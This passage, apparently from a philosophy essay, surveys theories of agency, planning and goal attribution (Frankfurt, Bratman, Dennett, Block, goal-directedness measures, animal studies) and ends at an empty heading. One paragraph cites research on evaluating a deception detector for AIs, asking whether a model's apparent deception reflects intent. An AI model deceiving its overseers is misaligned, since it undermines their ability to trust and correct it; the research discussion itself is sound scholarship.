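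David Enoch raised a different objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody can be an agent without trying to unify herself, someone could reply that she is content to be a *shmagent*, who behaves much as agents do but lacks this aim. Enoch compares her to someone who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate the opponent. He may not be playing chess, but that gives him a reason to aim at checkmate only if he already has a reason to play.

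Defenders of Korsgaard answer that agency, unlike chess, is not optional, because even asking whether to be an agent is a way of deliberating. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to care about playing it well. This seems right as an objection to Korsgaard's main purpose, which is to derive moral requirements from agency. It does less damage to her claim about what makes an action someone's own, since that claim can be true whether or not that person has a reason to care. But it does show that the need for unity is no evidence that people have it, since many might get by as shmagents.

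### When the disowned motive is the better one

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is theft and sets out to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't do it and says the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because his reluctance to hand Jim over is a response to Jim's being a person. Huck has come to see this through their time together, although he lacks the principles to say so. On Watson's account, however, Huck's values favour handing Jim over, and on Frankfurt's he has apparently externalised the motive that saves Jim. Both accounts seem to identify Huck with the wrong side of his conflict.

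Arpaly finds the same pattern in decisions about one's own good. In her example, Emily believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and unhappy because the work doesn't suit her. She quits and thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly holds that quitting is more rational than following Emily's best judgement would have been, because her feelings respond to good reasons that she missed when deliberating. Some phone breaks might be like this, if the user is too tired to work well and doesn't admit it.

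Frankfurt can answer that people often identify with a motive without being fully aware of doing so, so Huck may have identified with his sympathy for Jim while condemning it aloud. But then identification no longer depends on what a person sincerely says she stands for, and an observer would have to infer it from how she behaves and feels over time. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder accept this and hold that a motive belongs to a person to the extent that it fits with the rest of her deep beliefs and desires, whether or not she endorses it.

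### What is left to science

None of these accounts predicts that a scanner will find a part of the brain that is the person. Ismael (2014) argues in *On Being Someone* that neuroscientists who fail to find such a part are looking for the wrong kind of thing. She contrasts *self-organising* systems, such as termite colonies, where order emerges as each member responds to its neighbours, with *self-governing* systems, such as democratic countries. A self-governing system pools information and makes decisions for the whole, and those decisions guide its parts. A jury's verdict, for example, belongs to the jury rather than to any one juror.

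Ismael also distinguishes combining information into one picture, reaching one opinion, and getting the parts to act on that opinion. A global workspace would at most do the combining. Her account is stricter than Frankfurt's because it requires a decision procedure that scores options by what is good for the whole system. It is less strict in that a routine the person doesn't deliberate about is still something they do, provided that deliberation could take control of it. Picking up the phone without noticing would then count as the woman's own act if she could stop once she paid attention, but a knee jerk would not.

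That condition is a claim about how brains work, and the philosophers don't test it. They assume that people can form attitudes towards their own motives and that these attitudes affect behaviour. But endorsing a goal is not enough to make it govern behaviour, as Shallice and Burgess's patients showed with their errands. Ismael allows that people may govern themselves less than they think and justify more of their behaviour afterwards. Researchers could measure this with an experiment like Heitmayer's, by asking people which of their filmed phone pick-ups they would rather not have made, then filming them again to see whether those pick-ups became rarer than the ones they endorsed.

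## Unity over time: Bratman's planning theory

If the woman at her desk endorses her work at nine o'clock but no longer does at ten past, the endorsement does her little good. Many things people care about also take longer than any one desire lasts. A degree takes years, and the first year has little point if the others don't follow. Michael Bratman argues that people deal with both problems by planning. On his account, plans connect what a person does today with what she does next month, and much of her unity as an agent over time consists in those connections.

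### Why desires are not enough

Suppose she would like to visit her sister in Edinburgh one weekend in June. Some days the desire is strong, and on others she would rather stay at home. If she waited until the Friday before and followed whichever desire was strongest, she might find the trains full or her sister away. To get there, she has to act in April on the assumption that she will go in June. Her desire in April is a poor basis for that assumption, because she knows it often changes.

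A person's desires can also leave options tied. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, writes that "we are planning creatures", who can settle on one of several equally attractive options. If two trains suit a traveller equally well, her desires give her no reason to prefer either, but once she has picked one, her sister knows when to meet her. A plan might also settle a choice between options that a person can't rank at all, such as a flat by the sea and a flat near her mother. So a person can have definite plans without having complete preferences.

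### What an intention does

Bratman starts from intentions about the future and asks what role they play that desires don't. Some philosophers had hoped to explain intention by desires and beliefs alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that stating the intention with which someone acts only redescribes what she is doing, in terms of something she favours and a belief about how her action relates to it. This works badly for the trip, because in April the traveller already intends to go but isn't yet doing anything to redescribe.

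An intention controls conduct. If she still intends to go to Edinburgh when Friday comes, and nothing prevents her, she will normally go, whereas a wish to go is only one influence among others. An intention also resists reconsideration, so she doesn't ask herself every morning whether to go, though she can reopen the question if something changes. And it gives her further problems to solve, such as how to get there.

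Bratman holds that plans must meet three norms:

- *Consistency*: she could carry out all her plans together if her beliefs were true.
- *Means-end coherence*: if she intends an end and believes that some step is necessary for it, she comes to intend that step in time to take it.
- *Stability*: she does not reopen a plan without good reason.

Desires face no such demands. She can want to spend the same weekend in Edinburgh and at home, but she can't sensibly intend both.

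### A trip planned in stages

| Month | What she settles | Problem this raises | Option this excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Visit her sister on the second weekend of June | How to travel | Going to the coast with a friend that weekend |
| April | Take the 5 p.m. train on the Friday | How to leave work in time | A meeting at 4.30 that day |
| May | Work through lunch and leave at 4 p.m. | How to finish that week's report early | Lunch with a colleague |

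In March her plan is only partial, which is useful because she doesn't yet know the train times or what her work will require. Each decision then narrows the options for the next. When the friend suggests the coast, she turns him down because she can't be in two places, without working out which weekend she would enjoy more. If she scored them that day, the coast might get 7 and Edinburgh 6, but the plan excludes the coast before any scoring, much as the cautious forager's limit on risk excluded the meadow. She chooses among the remaining options, such as the train and the plane, by her desires and beliefs in the ordinary way.

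Excluding an option rated 7 in favour of one rated 6 looks like a mistake, but Bratman defends it on the grounds that people have limited time and attention. Suppose she has twenty doubts about the trip before June, and each would take an hour to review properly. If she found one improvement, worth five hours of effort to her, she would have spent twenty hours to gain the equivalent of five. A habit of reviewing the plan only when something important changes might take two hours and keep most of the gain. Bratman judges such habits by their general results, not case by case.

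He limits this defence to cases in which she doesn't stop to deliberate about whether to reopen the plan. If she has thought it through and seen that the coast would be better, all things considered, then sticking to Edinburgh because the habit usually benefits her would be a kind of rule-worship.

Computer scientists drew on this theory to build *belief-desire-intention* software, which stores information about its surroundings, objectives it might pursue and the plans it is committed to. In simulations that David Kinny and Michael Georgeff reported in 1991, programs that rarely reconsidered their plans did better when the surroundings changed slowly, and programs that reconsidered often did better when the surroundings changed fast.

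### From planning to self-governance

Someone might accept that the norms are useful in general and still ask why she should follow them when breaking them would do no harm. According to a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Metapsychology, the practical answer is sufficient, because a person who intends an end and ignores the necessary means will fail to achieve it. Bratman thinks the norms need more support. In *Rational Planning Agency* he asks whether a planner would still accept them after reflecting on them, and Bratman (2016) adds that planning helps support self-governance. If a planner's intentions conflict, she has no clear position on the matter, so she can't govern herself in that respect.

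Frankfurt and Watson disagreed about which of a person's attitudes speak for her, and Bratman uses planning to answer that question too. He calls general intentions, such as an intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives, *policies*. His sense of the word is narrower than the patchwork view's, because a person has to adopt a policy. Some policies are about what to treat as a reason. The woman at her desk might have a policy of giving no weight before noon to her wish to see her messages. She will still feel the wish, but when she deliberates she won't count it as a reason to pick up the phone.

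Watson had objected that a higher-order desire is only another desire. Bratman answers that such a policy represents where she stands because it connects her thinking over time. It leads her to deliberate in similar ways on Monday and on Thursday, and it refers back to her earlier decisions and forward to later ones. In a tradition that goes back to John Locke, connections like these also make her the same person from one week to the next. Bratman adds a condition like Frankfurt's satisfaction, that the policy must not conflict with her other policies of the same kind.

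Bratman's account handles one sort of case better than Watson's. Two people may agree that a life in medicine and a life in music are equally good, yet one may give music great weight in her decisions while the other gives it almost none. Their shared judgement about value can't explain this difference, but their policies can. The account is weaker when a policy outlasts its purpose. A man who resolved at twenty never to treat his own tiredness as a reason to rest may still follow that policy at fifty, and it may organise his life effectively. If he has come to feel trapped by it, it is hard to see why it represents his own point of view.

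### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about how much control people have over their intentions. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account before you are due to drink.

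Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that, so you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this tonight, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to drink, however much the intention would be worth.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defended views on which a rational person can adopt a plan because the plan as a whole is best, and then carry it out. On such a view, she could form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it, because being ill and rich is better than being well without the money. Bratman disagrees, although he also wants plans to withstand passing changes of preference. He asks whether the person would regret having followed the plan once it was complete. If the woman at her desk wants a break at ten past nine but keeps working, she can expect to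 be glad of it at noon. If she drinks the toxin, she can expect to wish that she hadn't, since the money was already hers. So she has reason to stick to the writing plan but not to the toxin plan.

Critics object that this test no longer concerns intentions, because it depends only on how she expects to feel at noon, and those feelings would count in favour of writing even if she had never planned to write. Bratman could answer that the plan determines which later moment matters. Without it, there would be no reason to prefer her view at noon to her view at half past nine, when she might be enjoying her phone. That answer seems good for plans with a clear end, but many plans, such as keeping fit, have none.

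### Plans that justify themselves

If plans give people reasons, a foolish plan might make a foolish action reasonable. A man who decides on a whim to bet his savings on a horse would then gain a reason to withdraw them. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

Bratman replies that an intention shapes deliberation without adding weight to either side. It determines which questions come up and which options are admissible, while the person's desires and beliefs provide the reasons for and against those options. Other philosophers answer that means-end coherence requires only that the gambler either withdraw his savings or drop the bet, and he has excellent reason to drop it.

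Plans do create ordinary reasons indirectly, by changing the facts. Suppose that in April a train costs £90 and a flight £80, and a traveller who is otherwise indifferent between them buys the train ticket by mistake. If she can't get a refund, by June the train costs her nothing more and the flight still costs £80, so the prices now give her good reason to take the train.

The harder case is when she changes her mind though nothing else has changed. If she has chosen between two equally good trains but hasn't yet bought a ticket or told anyone, switching to the other seems harmless. Bratman can say that switching without reason is a bad habit in a planner, but a sceptic can fairly reply that this one switch leaves her no worse off.

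### Whether rationality makes demands across time

Brian Hedden rejects the norm of stability altogether. A *time-slice* is a person as she is at one moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two people. According to Lenman's critical review, *Reasons without Humans*, the book's two central claims are that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time, and that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should guide her just as her beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

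One motivation is that rationality should depend on what is in a person's mind now. If she has entirely forgotten a plan, it seems wrong to call her irrational for departing from it. Another motivation comes from puzzle cases about personal identity. If a machine made two perfect copies of her and destroyed the original, it would be unclear whether either copy was the person who had planned the trip, but it seems clear enough what each copy should do next.

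DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* draws on Hedden to doubt that a rational agent must keep to what it earlier judged best. On this view, a woman who prefers writing at nine and scrolling on her phone at ten past has made no mistake, provided each preference is reasonable when she has it. Nor has she made one if she pays £10 at noon to swap flats and £10 at one o'clock to swap back because her preference has changed. Her earlier and later selves are like two neighbours who pay to undo each other's choices, which wastes money without making either of them irrational. She can still influence her later self, for instance by leaving her phone in another room.

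The main objection is that much of what people do takes time. The review of *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which requires a student to choose a subject and keep to it. Justin Snedegar's *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one demand across time, to fill in the details of partial plans. A student who means to graduate but never chooses a subject seems irrational, though on any particular day she could have left the choice until the next. A defender of time-slices can say she goes wrong on the last day for choosing, when she intends to graduate and knows she must choose that day, but doesn't intend to. That is a mistake, but her months of delay also seem to be part of what went wrong. Hedden allows that there may be requirements on extended processes such as reasoning,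 provided they derive from more basic requirements that apply at a single time.

His thesis is about what rationality requires, so it doesn't settle how unified people actually are. But if he is right, a person whose goals change from hour to hour has no defect that planning needs to fix, and planning is only a convenience.

### Whether plans change what people do

Intentions affect behaviour, but the effect is modest. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which some participants received a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

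The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people would do better with *implementation intentions*, plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". The woman at her desk might decide, "If I get stuck on a sentence, I will read the last paragraph aloud." *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), the largest recent meta-analysis, combined 642 tests and found average effects between d = 0.27 and d = 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the average effect was lowest for behaviour, at 0.27, and was 0.36 over all outcomes.

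These figures are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. One correction for this bias barely changed the overall average, leaving it at 0.35, but a stricter method reduced it to 0.15, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.22. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 puts the average planner ahead of about 64% of people without such a plan, and 0.15 puts her ahead of about 56%. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, though it remains above zero under both corrections.

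Single studies vary just as widely. Among 114 women at a rural English medical practice, 92% of those who wrote down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening attended within three months, against 69% of the others. But these women were already highly motivated, and only half of the women who received the questionnaire had returned it. In a study of 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania, 43.8% of those assigned to receive a call prompting them to make a voting plan voted, against 42.9% of those assigned no call. Many people in the first group never answered the phone, and part of the difference may come from the call itself, not the plan.

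Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found a similar average effect, 0.31, across 42 studies of children. They write that such plans seem to work by making the cue easier to notice and linking it to the response, so that the person acts at once and with little conscious control. In effect, someone who makes such a plan in the morning uses deliberation to install a policy that runs without deliberation in the afternoon. Breitwieser and Reinelt also cite evidence that if-then plans help people with frontal lobe damage. That makes sense if these patients, like the three who failed at their errands, have trouble recalling an intention without a cue.

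An action triggered by a cue could outlast its purpose, as the overtrained rats' lever-pressing did. If-then plans seem more closely tied to goals, since Sheeran and colleagues found that the plans had larger effects among people who were highly motivated to pursue the goal. But that finding comes from comparing studies and groups of people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person makes a plan and then stops wanting its result.

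## Whether goals are facts or an interpreter's description

An observer watching someone carry out an if-then plan may be unable to tell whether she still wants its result or is only responding to the cue. Daniel Dennett doubted that the answer is a fact hidden inside her. On his view, wanting something is roughly a matter of behaving in ways that make sense for someone who wants it, so an observer who could predict everything she would do would miss nothing about her goals.

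Dennett described three *stances* from which someone can predict what a system, such as a chess computer, will do. From the *physical stance*, an engineer predicts the computer's next move by tracing currents through its circuits. From the *design stance*, she ignores the circuits and assumes the machine will do what its programmers designed it to do. From the *intentional stance*, she assumes it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a move that makes sense given those goals and beliefs. She needs to know nothing about the program, but her prediction is less exact. Dennett says the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves in chess, which would leave three moves out of thirty.

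*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, by Lederman and Mahowald, describes *interpretationism* as the general view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system doesn't need a particular internal state corresponding to each desire, and it need not be conscious or intelligent. A thermostat might therefore want the room to be 20°C, though its behaviour is so easy to predict from its design that attributing a desire to it adds little.

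### Real patterns

Goals may be real even if we attribute them only as a way of predicting behaviour. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are abstractions that physicists use to make good predictions. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He thinks useful abstractions deserve to count as real because they capture patterns in the world.

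For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a record of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a set of printed frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars, with random errors added. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 *bits*, or answers to yes-or-no questions. If only nine dots are wrong, it takes fewer bits to send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions, which takes about 90 bits at about 10 per exception. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, such a list would be longer than the frame, but an efficient code could still send the frame in about 730 bits. If half are wrong, starting from the bars saves nothing.

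Goals can pass the same test. Suppose a camera recorded a woman's movements for a week. The description "she is trying to finish a report by Friday" would account for much of the recording, including the hours at her desk, the trip to the library and the invitation she turned down. An observer would then need to list only the details and the exceptions.

Dennett calls his position mild realism. He places it between those of Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs must be structures in the brain, like formulas in an inner language, and Paul Churchland, who denied that beliefs exist.

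### When behaviour compresses only partly

On the patchwork view, a person's behaviour resembles a frame with many wrong dots, except that the errors are not random. Suppose an observer records whether the woman at her desk writes or picks up her phone at each of 100 moments, and she picks up the phone at 27 of them. Without a pattern, the record takes 100 bits. If the observer supposes that she wants to write and sometimes slips at random, an efficient code shortens it to about 84. Suppose also that the phone was in sight at 30 of those moments, including all 27 pick-ups. An observer who knows when the phone was in sight can use two policies, "write when the phone is out of sight" and "usually pick it up when it is in sight", and needs only about 14 bits to record what she did. These figures leave out the bits needed to state the goal or the policies, which would be a small share of the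 total in a long record.

The two policies describe this record much better than one goal with random slips, but the goal describes her behavior better when circumstances vary. If her laptop fails, she borrows another, and if the office is noisy, she goes to the library. The goal covers both cases, whereas a list of policies needs a new entry for each. Over a whole year, the shortest description would probably combine the goal with a few policies for its regular exceptions.

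By Dennett's test, the goal and the phone policy would then both be real patterns in her behaviour. The unified-agent view and the patchwork view would differ on how much of her behaviour each kind of pattern accounts for, and the answer could be a matter of degree. She might also have clear goals in one part of her life, such as her work, and few elsewhere.

A difficulty is that an observer can divide the same record into pattern and noise in many ways. The pick-ups could count as lapses from writing or as part of a second goal, staying in touch with friends. In a passage that the blog New Savanna (2015) quotes, Dennett says that if two conflicting interpretations ever made equally good sense of an entity's whole history, no deeper facts would settle which was right. He thought such a tie very unlikely.

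### Goals inside the system

Realists like Fodor think a goal has to be something in the system that represents an outcome and helps bring it about. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey theories of representation, some of which require internal states to carry information about the world and some of which require those states to cause behaviour. On the realist view, the lookup table that heats a house is further from having a goal than the planning program, because none of its entries represents the target.

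The best-known argument for looking inside a system comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and yet only one be intelligent, because of how they process information. Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything the two have typed so far, and gives the next line. It would answer as sensibly as a person does, but Block argues that it has no intelligence. The argument extends to goals, since such a machine could haggle skilfully over the price of a car without anything in it that represents getting a bargain.

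Block allows that a being can be intelligent without thinking as humans do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on different principles from ours, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He denies intelligence only to systems with certain kinds of inner processing.

Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with lines that another person whispers to him. The comparison seems right about where the machine's lines come from, but a judge who hears only the lines could not detect their source, so the objection depends on facts beyond the conversation.

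Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. If conversations ran to only 100 words, and ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This does not refute Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but it does mean that a real brain can't work this way. Something much more compact must generate a person's behaviour, though it need not contain explicit goals. The lookup machine is like Dennett's dot-by-dot record. An observer could describe its conversations far more briefly by attributing goals to it, but the machine itself would still store every conversation in full.

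In practice, a system with a goal and a system with a reflex rarely behave the same way in every situation, so changing the situation often shows which one is present. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may intend to deceive its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. They add that for current language models, the facts about goals may not settle such cases.

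### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function that the system might be maximising.
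2. Work out what agents with that utility function would do at every level of competence. For a single decision, the softmax choice rule gives these predictions, with β running from perfectly reliable choice to pure chance and on to perfectly reliable avoidance.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this best model gave to each choice, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

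In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right. Suppose it goes to the cheese 90% of the time, and that cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best β is about 1.1, which makes the softmax rule predict exactly 90%. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for random guessing. The difference is about 0.37 *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

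| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The top score of 0.69 nats is one bit, the amount of information needed to record a choice between left and right. So the score is how much shorter, per choice, a record of the mouse's behaviour becomes when we attribute the goal to it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that chooses it 90% of the time, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the scores of mice that avoid the cheese negative.

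In one simulation, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As the experimenters enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for pursuing that goal fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and seemed to be pursuing only those.

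The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. If goals can be about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score, just as some utility function fits even a stone lying still. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering goals about the state of the world instead. A system with a goal that nobody thought to test will get a misleadingly low score. The researchers therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goals.

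### Objections to the measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In one of its cases, a mouse is in a corridor with no cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard say that MacDermott and colleagues' definition would therefore make any agent goal-directed towards things it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this, but point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so the mouse is as directed towards the cheese as it could be. This objection seems weak if the score measures evidence, because a corridor without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, and a researcher could get that evidence by adding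 some.

Their objection about *granularity*, or how finely to describe a goal, is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat now or something to store for later. Goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score. Experiments can separate some of them. For example, pairing sweetened water with nausea separates wanting the water from merely pressing the lever. But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

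The measure has no penalty for complicated goals, so it also tends to favour detailed ones. Suppose a light is on half the time, and a mouse always goes to the cheese when it is on and moves at random when it is off. The mouse reaches the cheese on 75% of trials, and the goal "cheese" scores 0.13. "Cheese when the light is on" scores 0.35, the average of 0.69 and 0. Refining goals this way would eventually make a patchwork of policies count as one agent with a very long list of conditions. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative way to stop goals from fitting behaviour too closely, but somebody would have to choose the size of the penalty.

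Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put a second mouse in the corridor. If each responds to the other, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, and an observer has to model what each expects the other to do. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which is mainly a practical limit. If the second mouse's way of responding stays fixed, an observer can treat it as part of the surroundings and score the first as before. The problem is harder when both keep adapting, as subagents in a brain would if they bargained with one another.

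The objection about granularity succeeds, but it doesn't show that goal-directedness depends entirely on the observer. Observers have to choose which goals to test and in what surroundings. Two observers who make the same choices will get the same score for the same mouse, even if they hoped for a different one.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goals, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's connections which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because such simple sorting tasks hardly involve goals, and researchers might succeed by recording a network's activity instead. Their biological example is more useful. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues,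 which found that brain activity in mice represented how far the animal had progressed towards a goal. If animals can reach goals this way, a realist who searches the brain for an explicit representation of each goal may not find one.

### Separating goals from mistakes

MacDermott and colleagues assume that an agent's errors follow the softmax rule, but people also make systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on such assumptions. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a *reward function*, which scores what she wants, and a *planner*, which covers how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases. They prove that even if an observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, every reward function would fit her behaviour when paired with a suitable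 planner. This is because, whatever she wants, there is always a planner that produces exactly her behaviour.

Suppose the woman at her desk writes every morning and scrolls every afternoon. Each of these explanations fits:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
| --- | --- |
| To finish the report | Sensibly in the morning, badly in the afternoon |
| To write in the morning and scroll in the afternoon | Perfectly |
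| To leave the report unfinished | Badly in the morning, sensibly in the afternoon |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine |

Most people would choose the first explanation, but it is probably not the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, the second and fourth explanations are among the simplest possible, because each adds almost nothing to a program that already produces her behaviour. The third is about as long as the first, since it only reverses the goal and the way she acts on it. The first has to specify which actions count as mistakes and how bad they are, and human biases make this complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a good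 reason to expect the first explanation to be longer than the second and fourth, though Armstrong and Mindermann have not proved that it must be.

Their result makes it easy to construct the tie that Dennett thought improbable. The shortest description of the woman's behaviour may well contain something like goals, but its length doesn't determine which part to call the goal and which to call the mistakes. Dennett could answer that the intentional stance assumes a largely rational agent, which excludes someone who reliably defeats her own aims. That rules out the third explanation but not the second, in which she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.

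An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. One such assumption is that people mostly choose what they want, and that their errors are random and rarer when the stakes are high. That is enough for the mouse, but it implies that the woman wants to scroll in the afternoon, because she does it every day. To call the scrolling a mistake, an observer must also assume, for example, that tiredness impairs her choices or that her regret the next morning is a good guide to what she wanted. Watson's appeal to what a person would say in a calm moment and Bratman's appeal to what she would later regret can both supply this extra assumption. Economists who test whether people's choices fit one set of preferences also have to decide which inconsistencies to count as errors.

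Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about one another's goals, and behaviour alone can't produce that agreement. The agreement is limited, however. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose and sometimes changed their minds. The assumptions could be derived from evolution only if human goals were roughly the same as evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly not the case.

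Looking inside an agent can narrow down what its goals might be. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he does have them. These goals are opposites, but calling is rational under either explanation. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the odds of the cards and not on Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more likely.

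This works only if the observer knows what the states inside Alice stand for. Variable names may help with this in a computer program, but in a brain, researchers have to infer it from how cells respond. That can be hard. For example, researchers dispute whether cells in the orbitofrontal cortex encode value or merely register which option is on offer.

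## Responses that defeat an animal's own goals

Some animals clearly work for food but lose it because of what they do on the way to it. Neuroscientists often take this as a sign that two control systems in one brain conflict.

The best-known early cases come from Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for shows. In 1961 they described pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a money box in return for food. The pigs did this well at first, but over weeks or months they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. A raccoon that could put one coin in a box would, when given two, rub them together for minutes without letting go. Pigs root in the ground for food, and raccoons rub and dip theirs, so the animals seemed to be treating the coins as food. The rooting grew stronger when the Brelands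 made the pigs hungrier, and a pig could end up without enough to eat for the day, which is hard to explain if the pigs simply liked rooting better than eating.

If a disc on the wall regularly lights up just before grain arrives, pigeons start to peck the disc, although pecking does nothing. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams made a peck at the lit disc cancel the grain, and pigeons went on pecking. A controller that learned only from the results of pecking would have stopped, because grain never followed a peck. Payzan-LeNestour and Doran (2024), in *Craving money*, cite a similar result in rats, which approached a light that signalled food even when this meant losing the food. The effect is not universal, and Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, say only that animals sometimes persist.

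### Chicks and retreating food

In an experiment published in 1986, Wayne Hershberger reversed the usual effect of walking for newborn chicks. He put food on a motorised cart on a straight track, and whenever the chick moved, the cart moved in the same direction at twice the speed (Ereira, Pujol and colleagues, 2021, *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space*).

Suppose the food starts 100 cm in front of the chick. If the chick walks 30 cm towards it, the food moves 60 cm farther off and the gap grows to 130 cm. If the chick walks 30 cm away, the food follows by 60 cm and the gap shrinks to 70 cm. In general, walking any distance towards the food widens the gap by that distance, and walking away narrows it by the same amount. The chick can therefore get the food only by walking 100 cm in the opposite direction, where the food catches up with it.

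Ereira and colleagues report that the chicks could not learn to retreat, while Dorfman and Gershman say that they struggled to. The chicks behaved like the thermostat with crossed wires. They could see the result of every step, so a planner would have turned round. But the experiment doesn't rule out a single learner. Outside the apparatus, walking towards something almost always brings it closer, and a learner that was very sure of this might need more contrary evidence than the chicks received.

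### Pressing and waiting for money

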